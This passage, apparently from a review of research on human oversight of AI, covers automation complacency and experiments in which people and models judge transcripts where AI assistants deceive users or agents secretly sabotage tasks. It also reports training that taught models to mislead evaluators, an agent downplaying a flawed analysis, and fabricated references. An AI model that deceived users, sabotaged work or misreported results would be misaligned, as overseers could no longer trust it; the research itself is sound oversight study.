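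Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents, which produce intermediate steps faster than users can review them. They argue that extended use also weakens the critical thinking and expertise that oversight requires. Their position paper draws on many kinds of study, including developers' accounts of their own work, and it supports the direction of the effect more strongly than any particular size.

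In 2010, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experimental evidence on automation complacency, by which they meant that people check an automated system too little and so miss failures they would have noticed when doing the job by hand. It occurs mainly when other tasks compete for attention. In one experiment they describe, people in a simulated cockpit steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. People detected about 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied over the session, but only about 33% when it stayed constant.

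Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also thought that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias. Training that exposed people to failures of the automation did reduce complacency. People trained this way checked the automation more carefully afterwards, although some still followed wrong advice.

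In the best-known case of automation complacency, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, her phone was streaming a television programme, and she had spent about a third of the trip looking down. She looked away again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it.

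The system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent, but a feature that Uber had added to prevent needless emergency braking delayed its response by one second, so the operator got no warning until about 0.2 seconds before the crash. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

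The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one some months earlier, and although a camera filmed the operator, managers rarely looked at the recordings. A single crash cannot show how often safety operators fail, and watching television at the wheel is misconduct as well as complacency. But Uber relied on one person's attention, on a route she had driven dozens of times, and had no effective way to check whether she was watching the road.

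### What improves detection

Airports do have such a method, called threat image projection. Software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into about 1–4% of the X-ray images of real bags (Buser, 2023, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*). Screeners learn immediately whether they spotted the inserted item, and the airport learns each screener's catch rate.

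In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether such items also help people find real targets. Students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in 10% of the real displays. The researchers added displays with a known target, followed by feedback, and varied which letter those displays contained. The table shows how much detection of a letter improved in the real displays. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

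| Share of inserted targets that were this letter | Effect size |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.16 (no reliable change) |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

In two further experiments, inserted items raised overall detection from 68.0% to 75.6% and from 68.7% to 74.4%, with no measurable rise in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often among the inserted items and did not search more of the display, which may explain why the benefit was so specific.

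Inserted items have other limits. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people read each scan. Buser cites a study in which a third of inserted threat images looked unrealistic, so some screeners may have learned to recognise the fakes. Buser also found that an airport needs about 100 inserted images per screener to get a minimally reliable measure of that person's performance.

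Many other remedies have not worked well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slower responses and pairs of searchers, and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. Those bursts also raised false alarms. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* describes a newer approach in which people are asked which item looks most like a target, whether or not one is present. This sharply reduced misses, but it means people choose an item in every picture. Becker and colleagues note that the high miss rate returned when other researchers asked people to decide whether the chosen item was a target.

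The evidence for short shifts is weaker than the rules imply. The EU limits continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, a figure that Buser believes came from laboratory vigilance research. In her laboratory study, professional screeners kept up their performance for an hour, and ten-minute breaks made no difference. Buser and colleagues then let 22 airport screeners work for up to 60 minutes at a time over four months. Their catch rate fell with time only when they had to inspect many images per minute. However, these screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the study provides little evidence about people who cannot choose when to stop.

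Buser and colleagues cite data from another airport, where a high workload did more harm. Among screeners who inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, the catch rate dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. The largest study, *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024), analysed 1,482 screeners' decisions on 642,035 inserted images, in sessions of up to 25 minutes. Each standard deviation of extra time on task lowered the odds of detection by about 2.5%, which would reduce a catch rate of 90% to 89.8%. Differences between individual screeners were much larger, so an airport might gain more from choosing and training screeners well than from shortening sessions that are already short.

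Mackworth's observers did better with feedback, but Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item increased the shift towards answering "nothing there" by 0.97 standard deviations, probably because nearly every message confirms that an empty picture was empty. Feedback on inserted items instead reminds people that targets exist. In Becker and colleagues' last experiment, it helped people find even the letter that made up only 20% of the inserted targets, though the effect was small (0.27, against 0.02 without feedback).

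### From dials and X-rays to text

How much of this applies to AI output depends on how a person monitors it. Mackworth's double step was brief, and an observer who looked away could not see it again. In screening, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the image stays in view until the expert moves on. A flagged conversation also stays in view. Someone who watches an agent's commands scroll past, ready to stop the agent, is closer to Mackworth's observers and the operator in Tempe, so the vigilance decrement is a greater concern there. Only tests on real coding sessions can show how far detection falls during a session.

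The effect of rarity seems more likely to carry over to monitoring AI. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in the effect between medical images, simulated baggage, everyday objects and letters, or between novices and professionals. But all of their studies involved visual search, and in most of the rare-target conditions 2–5% of displays contained a target. They don't show how rarity affects a reader who meets one harmful conversation in 100,000.

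With text, rarity may instead lead people to flag more. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues asked people to judge proposals for scientific studies, and as unethical proposals became rarer, people called more of the ambiguous ones unethical. Caruso and colleagues attribute much of the difference from visual search to feedback, which Levari's participants did not get. Reviewers of AI conversations also seldom learn whether they were right. Rarity could therefore lead them to raise more false alarms on borderline content, while they might still miss a clearly harmful passage deep in a long transcript.

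Fleck and Mitroff's correction key would be easy to copy. A user who approves an agent's actions one keystroke after another may work as fast as their participants did. Delaying each approved action by a few seconds, with a button to cancel it, might let users correct some slips, but it wouldn't help those who never read the request.

People in these experiments would usually recognise a target if they looked straight at it, but even a rested, fully attentive reader of text can miss a subtle bug or an invented citation. Breaks and inserted test items will do little to help readers catch such errors.

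## Experiments in which people check AI answers for errors and deception

Researchers measure how often attentive readers miss such errors by giving people questions or transcripts for which the researchers already know the right answer. Sessions are short and errors are common, so fatigue and rarity have little effect, and the tests are easier than real monitoring in those two respects.

### People and an AI model on the same items

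Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared people with an AI model on 1,886 items from nine sources. Some items test expert knowledge, fact-finding, logic or comprehension of long stories, and others are transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user. The 420 participants were lay people recruited online, who each answered about 18 items in just under an hour. For each item, the researchers compared the majority answer of three people with the most common of 20 answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

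The researchers left out one source that was too easy for the model and used 40% of the remaining items to tune their methods, which left 952 for the test. People answered 49.9% of these correctly when their answers were combined by majority vote, and 43.5% without the vote. The model answered 68.9% correctly.

In most of the items, people had to solve a problem rather than check someone else's solution, so the overall gap is only indirect evidence about monitoring. The three sets of transcripts resemble monitoring more closely. In Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor may try to get a user to click a suspicious link, run code or hand over a researcher's email address. In Web of Lies, an assistant may argue for false answers to factual questions. In SHADE-Arena, an agent does an office task and may also secretly do something harmful, such as moving money to an unauthorised account.

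People had to say whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious, yes or no, so random guessing would be right half the time. Always answering "suspicious" would do better, because about two thirds of the transcripts were deceptive.

| Transcripts | Test items | People | GPT-5-mini | Coin toss | Always "suspicious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 50% | 64% |
| Web of Lies | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 50% | 67% |
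| SHADE-Arena | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 50% | 67% |

(The last column is for the full sets of 100, 100 and 106 transcripts, from which the test items come.)

On Hidden Agenda, people beat the model by one transcript. On SHADE-Arena, both would have scored higher by calling every transcript suspicious. People scored below chance, though 64 transcripts are too few to show that they were really worse than random guessing.

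Part of the problem may be how Xu and colleagues labelled the SHADE-Arena transcripts. They counted a transcript as deceptive only if the agent completed its harmful task, so a reviewer who noticed a failed attempt could be marked wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with several of the same authors, mentions one such transcript that did contain the data theft an AI model had described. Participants in the follow-up got about 61% of SHADE-Arena transcripts right, so the 42% figure is not a stable estimate of what people can do, though 61% is still a poor score on a yes-or-no question.

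The results on the other two sets are more encouraging than they look, because every deceptive transcript in them had worked on the original user. A Hidden Agenda transcript counted as deceptive only if the user had done what the assistant secretly wanted, and a Web of Lies transcript only if the user had given up or come to doubt a correct answer. If the test items had the same share of deceptive transcripts as the full sets, the accuracy figures imply that people recognised at least 74% of the deceptive transcripts in Hidden Agenda and 60% in Web of Lies. Readers told to look for deception seem to have an advantage over users who came for help with something else.

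People and the model also detected different warning signs. In Hidden Agenda, people caught social manipulation that the model missed, such as a tutor steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address. They missed technical threats that the model detected, such as suspicious links presented as educational resources. In SHADE-Arena, people caught behaviour that resembles everyday fraud, while the model detected sabotage inside routine work, such as allocating the wrong amounts of money. Finding that kind of sabotage requires checking each action against the instructions. Xu and colleagues found these patterns by reading the items on which people and the model disagreed, so the patterns needed testing on new data.

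### Routing by confidence

If people and AI make different mistakes, choosing whichever answer is right for each item would be more accurate than relying on either alone. Xu and colleagues tried to do this using the model's confidence. The model stated how sure it was of each answer, and the researchers used the tuning items to adjust these numbers to match how often the model was right. They then kept the model's answer when its adjusted confidence was above a chosen threshold and used the people's answer when it was below. Some versions also used the people's confidence.

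The best version got 69.3% of the 952 test items right, only 0.4 percentage points (about four items) more than the model alone.

One reason is that people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even choosing the better answer every time would have raised accuracy only to 77.8%. By subtraction, the model was right and people wrong on about 28%. Handing items to people at random would therefore lose about three correct answers for each one gained. Some of the 8.9% is probably luck as well. On yes-or-no questions, random guessing corrects half of a model's mistakes on average, and no routing rule can predict which half.

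The other reason is that the model's confidence did not identify the right items to hand to people. This problem was worst on the deception transcripts, where monitoring matters most. There, the model's confidence was about as high when it was wrong as when it was right. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring and adjusting confidence, and none did noticeably better than chance on these transcripts. Adjustment can correct a model whose confidence is generally too high, but it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones if both come with the same confidence. The routing rules ended up keeping the model's answer on 93–99% of all items.

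The study's participants were lay people, and experts might correct far more of the model's errors on science questions. The study used only one small AI model, and stronger models have since overtaken it. Participants could also use the internet and other AI tools as long as they did not rely exclusively on AI, so AI may have contributed to some of the "human" answers. The study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain as small as 0.4 points, so the result is compatible with no gain.

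Shi and colleagues tested routing more widely, with two larger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They tried 260 combinations of test set, confidence measure, adjustment and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, routing did on average 0.3 points worse than always using the better of the two sources.

They also turned the patterns from the earlier study into written instructions for an AI router, which read each question and sent it to a person or to the AI. On average this did no better than the AI alone. On three sets about deception and unsafe actions, the instructions and the confidence measure based on repeated answers all missed the same 59% of the cases in which people could have corrected the AI, compared with 3–4% on the other sets. One cause was that the AI sometimes gave the same wrong answer every time.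 On unsafe tasks for a household robot, these errors kept the confidence measure from using 39 correct human answers.

People may still be useful as a second opinion. A perfect choice between Sonnet's and Gemini's answers would have been right on 74.9% of the test items, compared with 78–79% for a perfect choice between either model's answers and people's. People were slightly less accurate than either model, but they added more than a second model did because their errors overlapped less with the models' errors. In practice, it is difficult to know when to believe the person over the model.

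### What happens when AI helps the reviewer

An organisation can give reviewers AI help and let them decide, instead of choosing between two finished answers. Shi and colleagues designed their study mainly to test this approach. Sampura Research led the study, with co-authors at Berkeley, Stanford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, covering facts, reasoning, bias, deception, unsafe actions and which of two AI replies a user preferred.

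Three people answered each item without AI help. Another three saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short justification, and with no sign of which one Sonnet favoured. Three more worked through smaller questions that Gemini had written, many of which it had already answered.

Overall accuracy hardly changed. The majority answer was right on 62.5% of items when people worked alone, 61.7% when they saw candidate answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But when people saw Sonnet's candidate answers, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, and rose by 7.3 points on the items it got right. The next table converts these results to 1,000 items, of which Sonnet would get 653 right and 347 wrong.

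| Correct answers by people | AI right (653 items) | AI wrong (347 items) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| Seeing candidate answers | 546 | 71 | 617 |

People gained 48 correct answers where the AI was right and lost 56 where it was wrong, so the total fell by only 8. If *p* is the share of items that the AI gets right, the change in overall accuracy is

*p* × (change where the AI is right) + (1 − *p*) × (change where it is wrong),

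or 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = −0.8 points.

The same calculation shows why overall accuracy becomes more misleading as AI improves. If people respond to the candidate answers in the same way but the AI is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy rises by about 5 points and the help looks like a clear success. Yet reviewers, whose job is to catch the AI's errors, still correct 44% fewer of them than they would without the help.

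Gemini's smaller questions had a similar effect. Accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on items that Gemini got wrong and rose by 11.5 points on items it got right. Here the rise outweighed the fall, so overall accuracy went up.

These figures only approximate how often people catch wrong AI answers, because the people working alone never saw the AI's answer, and someone who disagrees with a wrong answer has noticed a problem even if their own answer is also wrong. The household-robot tasks measure this more directly, because people had to decide whether a plan was safe. Working alone, they recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with the smaller questions. They also approved more of the safe plans when they had help, so the drop may partly reflect a greater reluctance to call any plan unsafe.

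One transcript shows how Sonnet's help can mislead people. A user asked which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend", and the assistant picked an answer that assumed the user was male. When then asked directly about the user's gender, the assistant replied that it had no information. All three people who worked alone recognised this as deceptive. Sonnet's favoured answer was that the reply was truthful, and two of the three people who saw its candidate answers agreed, even though the correct reading was also on their screens.

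On a set of deception questions, when Sonnet favoured a wrong answer but another listed answer was right, people who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time. They did not know which answer Sonnet favoured, so the justification for the wrong answer may have persuaded them.

Shi and colleagues cannot establish how much of the change the help caused. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. On the household-robot tasks, all the unaided judgements came from only 11 people. The AI that produced the candidate answers also lacked web search, which hurt results on a set of fact-finding questions, where accuracy fell by 26.3 points. Without that set, overall accuracy would have risen slightly. On a set about bias, accuracy was more than 30 points higher with either kind of help.

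Xu and colleagues had tried similar methods on 122 test items about which GPT-5-mini was least confident. Seeing the model's two likeliest answers raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% where the model was right, and from 19.3% to 24.6% where it was wrong, though the second increase could be due to chance. In both studies, such help worked mainly when the AI was right. Their results differ on whether it does harm when the AI is wrong, perhaps because Xu and colleagues used only items on which the model was unsure.

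Their other method, which split each item into smaller questions, got all 17 deception transcripts wrong. In one, a tutor secretly tried to make the user click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model split this transcript into ten questions about weeds, groundcover and cats, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the reviewers could have answered all ten correctly without learning anything about the deception.

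### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

An earlier experiment suggested that training could make errors harder to spot even without an assistant. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce answers that people would approve of. After the training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, with 3 to 10 minutes to check each answer, rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programs.

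Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since found major bugs in the experiment, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* According to their analysis, the system that scored answers to the reading questions during training was never given the story, and in 86–88% of examples the model being trained was given too little of it to work out the answer. The model could therefore learn to sound convincing but could hardly learn to answer correctly. When they corrected one of the two reading experiments, they no longer found evidence that the model learned to mislead people. They did not re-analyse the programming experiment, and in a LessWrong post they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The general worry remains reasonable, although the reading results no longer support it.

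### Human decisions in AI-assisted social science

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) report a much more favourable result for human oversight in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*. They had AI agents carry out 280 social-science studies, from finding a research question to drafting a paper, using four large collections of data. In 100 of these runs, agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through every stage without human decisions. In another 100, the same model did the reasoning and writing, but fixed code prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a human researcher made three decisions.

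The researcher first chose the research question. Before seeing the final estimates, they approved or rejected the identification strategy, which is the argument for treating a pattern in the data as cause and effect. At the end, they decided whether the paper could be published. Three experts who did not know how each study was produced graded whether the question could be answered with the data, whether the causal argument was credible, and whether the text matched the results.

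Zhu and colleagues found a critical failure in 72% of the runs without human decisions and 16% of the runs with them. Invented references and other fabrications were the main failure in 21 runs without human decisions and 3 with them. The difference in failure rates was largest for population registers from Qing-dynasty China, at 88% without human decisions and 16% with them. The researchers suggest that oversight helps most with data unfamiliar to the model, although they could not observe what data the model was trained on.

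The difference between the two groups cannot be attributed entirely to the human researcher, because the groups also differed in who wrote the code. The remaining 80 runs separated the effects of these changes, with 20 runs in each combination.

| Failure rate | Human decisions | No human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data and statistics | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the AI | 45% | 70% |

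On average, human decisions lowered the failure rate by 20 percentage points and fixed code lowered it by 30. Across both rows, 13 of 40 runs failed with human decisions and 21 of 40 failed without them, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the whole arrangement reduces failures, but weaker evidence that the human decisions do.

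The 16% also depends on what counts as a failure. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the researcher refused to approve a flawed paper. By the graders' standards, 35% of the runs with human decisions lacked a credible causal argument, compared with 69% of the runs without human decisions. So at least 19 of the 100 runs with human decisions lacked a credible causal argument but did not count as failures.

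Counting them this way makes sense for a safeguard, which is meant to stop bad work. But Zhu and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, and a researcher who refused every paper would have a failure rate of zero. The rule may also have weakened the blinding, since a record that ends with a human refusal could only come from one of the two groups.

In one case, the arrangement helped a human researcher catch a flawed study. An AI system proposed to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents before and after the scheme began. This method works only if the two groups were following similar trends beforehand, and the fixed code tested for that and found that they were not. The AI played the problem down in its early drafts, but later rounds of review made it explicit, and the researcher then refused to approve the paper.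 A standard test had already produced the evidence, so the researcher did not have to discover the flaw by reading a polished text.

### What made the favourable designs different

The researcher in that experiment had expertise, evidence, and the power to stop a whole study. Most participants in the less favourable experiments were lay people who spent a few minutes on each item. No study varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are uncertain, but some smaller experiments help narrow them down.

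Expertise does not ensure that people catch AI errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings, for a *d′* of about 1.1. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. They also changed their own ratings almost as often after seeing a correct AI rating (17%) as after a wrong one (21%). Professionals who must act on an AI recommendation face further pressures, such as responsibility for the outcome.

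Extra time seems to help only if reviewers can use it to learn something new. In Shi and colleagues' study, some kinds of help made people much slower without making them more accurate. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes left defects with no visible sign. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed a defect. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others misread evidence of it.

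The kind of help also matters, because a justification mainly gives reviewers a reason to agree rather than something to check, such as a citation. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that gives citations for its assessments, with people who review requests for court rulings against defendants who have not responded. The tool raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, and there was no evidence that they caught fewer problems. Shi and colleagues also cite an earlier fact-checking study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict.

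Finally, the social-science researcher made only three decisions per study, each of which could change or end the study. With so few decisions, a person has time to consider each one carefully. This approach suits agents whose work passes through a few points where a mistake would have serious consequences. It is harder to apply to a chatbot service, where each of millions of conversations is a separate piece of work, or to an agent that asks for permission before every command.

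## Professionals who must judge an AI recommendation

Radiologists, teachers and lawyers know much more about the material they check than the lay participants in most of the experiments above, and they are accountable for the result. Expertise helps people resist wrong AI advice, but how much it helps varies widely between studies, and most of the professionals studied still accepted a good deal of the wrong advice.

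### Experience and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious it looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

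| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, so a hospital could not have used those cases to tell which radiologists would resist a wrong one. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists judged more than twice as many cases correctly as the beginners, but they still misjudged over half.

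The gap between the two columns is larger than the harm from wrong suggestions because it also includes the help readers got from right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions against applying the percentages directly to practice because the system was simulated. Wrong suggestions were also common, and readers who saw them less often might have trusted the system more and caught a smaller share of them.

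In a smaller experiment, AI errors did not worsen the results of the most experienced readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, with and without AI markings. Some of the markings falsely flagged harmless features. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the markings, but in only 7 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few people in each group, the result may depend heavily on who took part.

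### A system that stops working

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians notice when an AI system that used to work well starts to malfunction. The 48 participants (18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced doctors) each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system that was supposedly 96% accurate.

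In fact the researchers set the advice by hand. It was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The later recordings were probably no harder, because half of the physicians also classified each sound before seeing the advice, and the accuracy of those first answers did not reliably change. Since the question was yes-or-no and the AI was always wrong in the last block, the physicians rejected 58% of its wrong recommendations there and accepted the other 42%.

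Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned without prompting that the system had deteriorated, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. A physician who realised that the advice in the last block was always wrong could have scored 100% there by answering the opposite. But each trial ended with the physician's rating and did not reveal the correct diagnosis, so the main clue was how often the advice conflicted with what the physician heard.

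In the first block, physicians using the AI were less accurate than the AI alone (81% against 90%). In the other three blocks, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than physicians answering unaided. Relying on the AI in the first block and on the physicians afterwards would have been most accurate, but most physicians did not notice a reason to switch.

Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience on the results, though 11 experienced doctors are too few to rule one out. The last block also changed two things at once, so the wrong advice may not account for all of the drop. A real fault could be subtler than a collapse to 0% within 40 cases, and physicians on a ward would have less time per case. But they would also have the patient in front of them and other test results to compare with the advice.

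### Forming a view first

A common remedy for automation bias is to have reviewers commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned half of the physicians in their study to do this, expecting them to catch more errors. In the last block of the study, these physicians were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's advice first.

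The evidence that forming a view first did harm is weak. A simple test on the published averages for that block gives a *t* value of about 1.75, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Across all four blocks, the groups performed about equally, so the safer conclusion is that forming a view first did not help.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the AI. Their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the system, even though those answers were as accurate as before. This was an exploratory finding, but self-doubt would have been reasonable given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, with independent errors. If they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and from the physician's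 point of view the chance that it is the AI is

(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) = 86%.

A physician who believes the 96% figure should usually defer to the system when they disagree, but frequent disagreements should eventually make the physician doubt that figure. On the same assumptions, the physician would disagree with a working system on about two cases in ten, but on eight in ten once the system was always wrong. One physician might attribute a run of disagreements to difficult cases. A hospital that recorded many physicians' first answers could spot the change much more easily, so first answers may help detect a fault even if they don't protect the physician who gives them.

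Other research gives more support to forming a view before seeing the AI's. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, people who saw an AI recommendation before making their own judgement deferred to it more, and the effect was particularly strong when physicians saw a language model's explanation first. But people who commit to an answer first can still abandon it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people read X-rays, then saw the AI's feedback and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points where it was wrong (9.6 among students).

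### The same error under two labels

Professionals may also treat an error differently because they think a machine made it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work, with its five answers marked as correct or incorrect, and a grade of 5 out of 10 attributed at random to either a colleague or an AI system. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, for which the fair grade was 8, so the 5 was too harsh. Others saw work with only one correct answer, for which the fair grade was 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

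| Average distance from the fair grade, in points | "Colleague" | "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Given grade too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Given grade too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and background, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference for harsh grades at 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label. They found no reliable difference for lenient grades, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an equally large effect.

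Because the work and the error were identical, the experiment isolates the effect of the supposed source on teachers' willingness to overrule a grade. It does not test whether AI errors are harder to find than human ones, because teachers had a list that made the right grade easy to work out, which they would not have when marking thirty essays. Goulas and colleagues think that the ambiguity and fatigue of real grading could make teachers either rely more on AI or judge more independently.

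The label also explains only a small part of the teachers' error. Even when they thought a colleague had given the harsh grade, they ended up 1.4 points from the fair grade on average, though the evidence was on the page. Some probably stayed close to the 5 because it was already there. Others may have had other reasons, such as reluctance to give a struggling student 2 out of 10.

The effect on harsh grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* calls this one of the study's most striking findings, but Goulas and colleagues advise caution because some of the estimates overlap.

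The paper attributes its main result to teachers seeing a strict AI grader as competent, but this explanation is also uncertain. Teachers rated the grader only after they had entered their own grade, and they rated the AI as less able than a colleague whether the grade was harsh or lenient. This is hard to reconcile with teachers deferring to the AI because they thought it more able.

### Training, and advice from language models

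The team that ran the teacher experiment is developing a training programme on AI oversight. Early evidence from medicine suggests that training alone will not be enough. In the newsletter *AI-Rx*, Patel describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on how language models work and how to spot their errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* appears to report the same trial. The physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the suggestions for three cases contained deliberate errors. Patel concludes that training did not prevent automation bias. However, all 44 had the training, so the trial can't show whether it reduced the bias.

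Warnings may make people more aware that an AI system makes mistakes. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants told about AI errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the others. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong. Noticing that a system makes errors is also easier than catching each one.

Experts can also get the facts right and still act on wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists who saw a language model's estimate of a patient's breast cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong but the trainees still put the scan in the right category, they changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the estimate in 19.4% of cases. They chose the wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3%. A test that scored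 only the category would have missed the mistakes in treatment.

### When a person improves on the AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The table gives average differences in standard deviations.

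| People with AI, compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| People alone, where they were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI alone, where it was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but adding a person to an AI system that was already better usually made the results worse.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two tasks from the same set of experiments. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When the task was to classify bird images, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

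The heart-sound study only partly fits this pattern. In its last three blocks, the physicians on their own outperformed the AI, yet its advice made them worse. They believed the system was highly accurate and did not know it had changed. People can judge when to overrule a system only if they know roughly how good it currently is.

These experiments predate today's models, which outperform people on many more tasks. Average accuracy weights every error equally, but a safeguard that stops a few disastrous errors may be worthwhile even if it leads to some needless corrections. Whether participants were experts made no significant difference to how well the human-AI combinations performed.

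Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think people can do better than the meta-analysis suggests. They re-examined its 74 papers and found that the typical experiment had 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 papers included feedback. When people got both explanations and feedback, the human and AI together tended to beat the better of the two working alone (+0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two (−0.31). None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the result. Feedback is also hard to provide in many jobs, because the right answer becomes known only months later or never.

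### Invented citations in court

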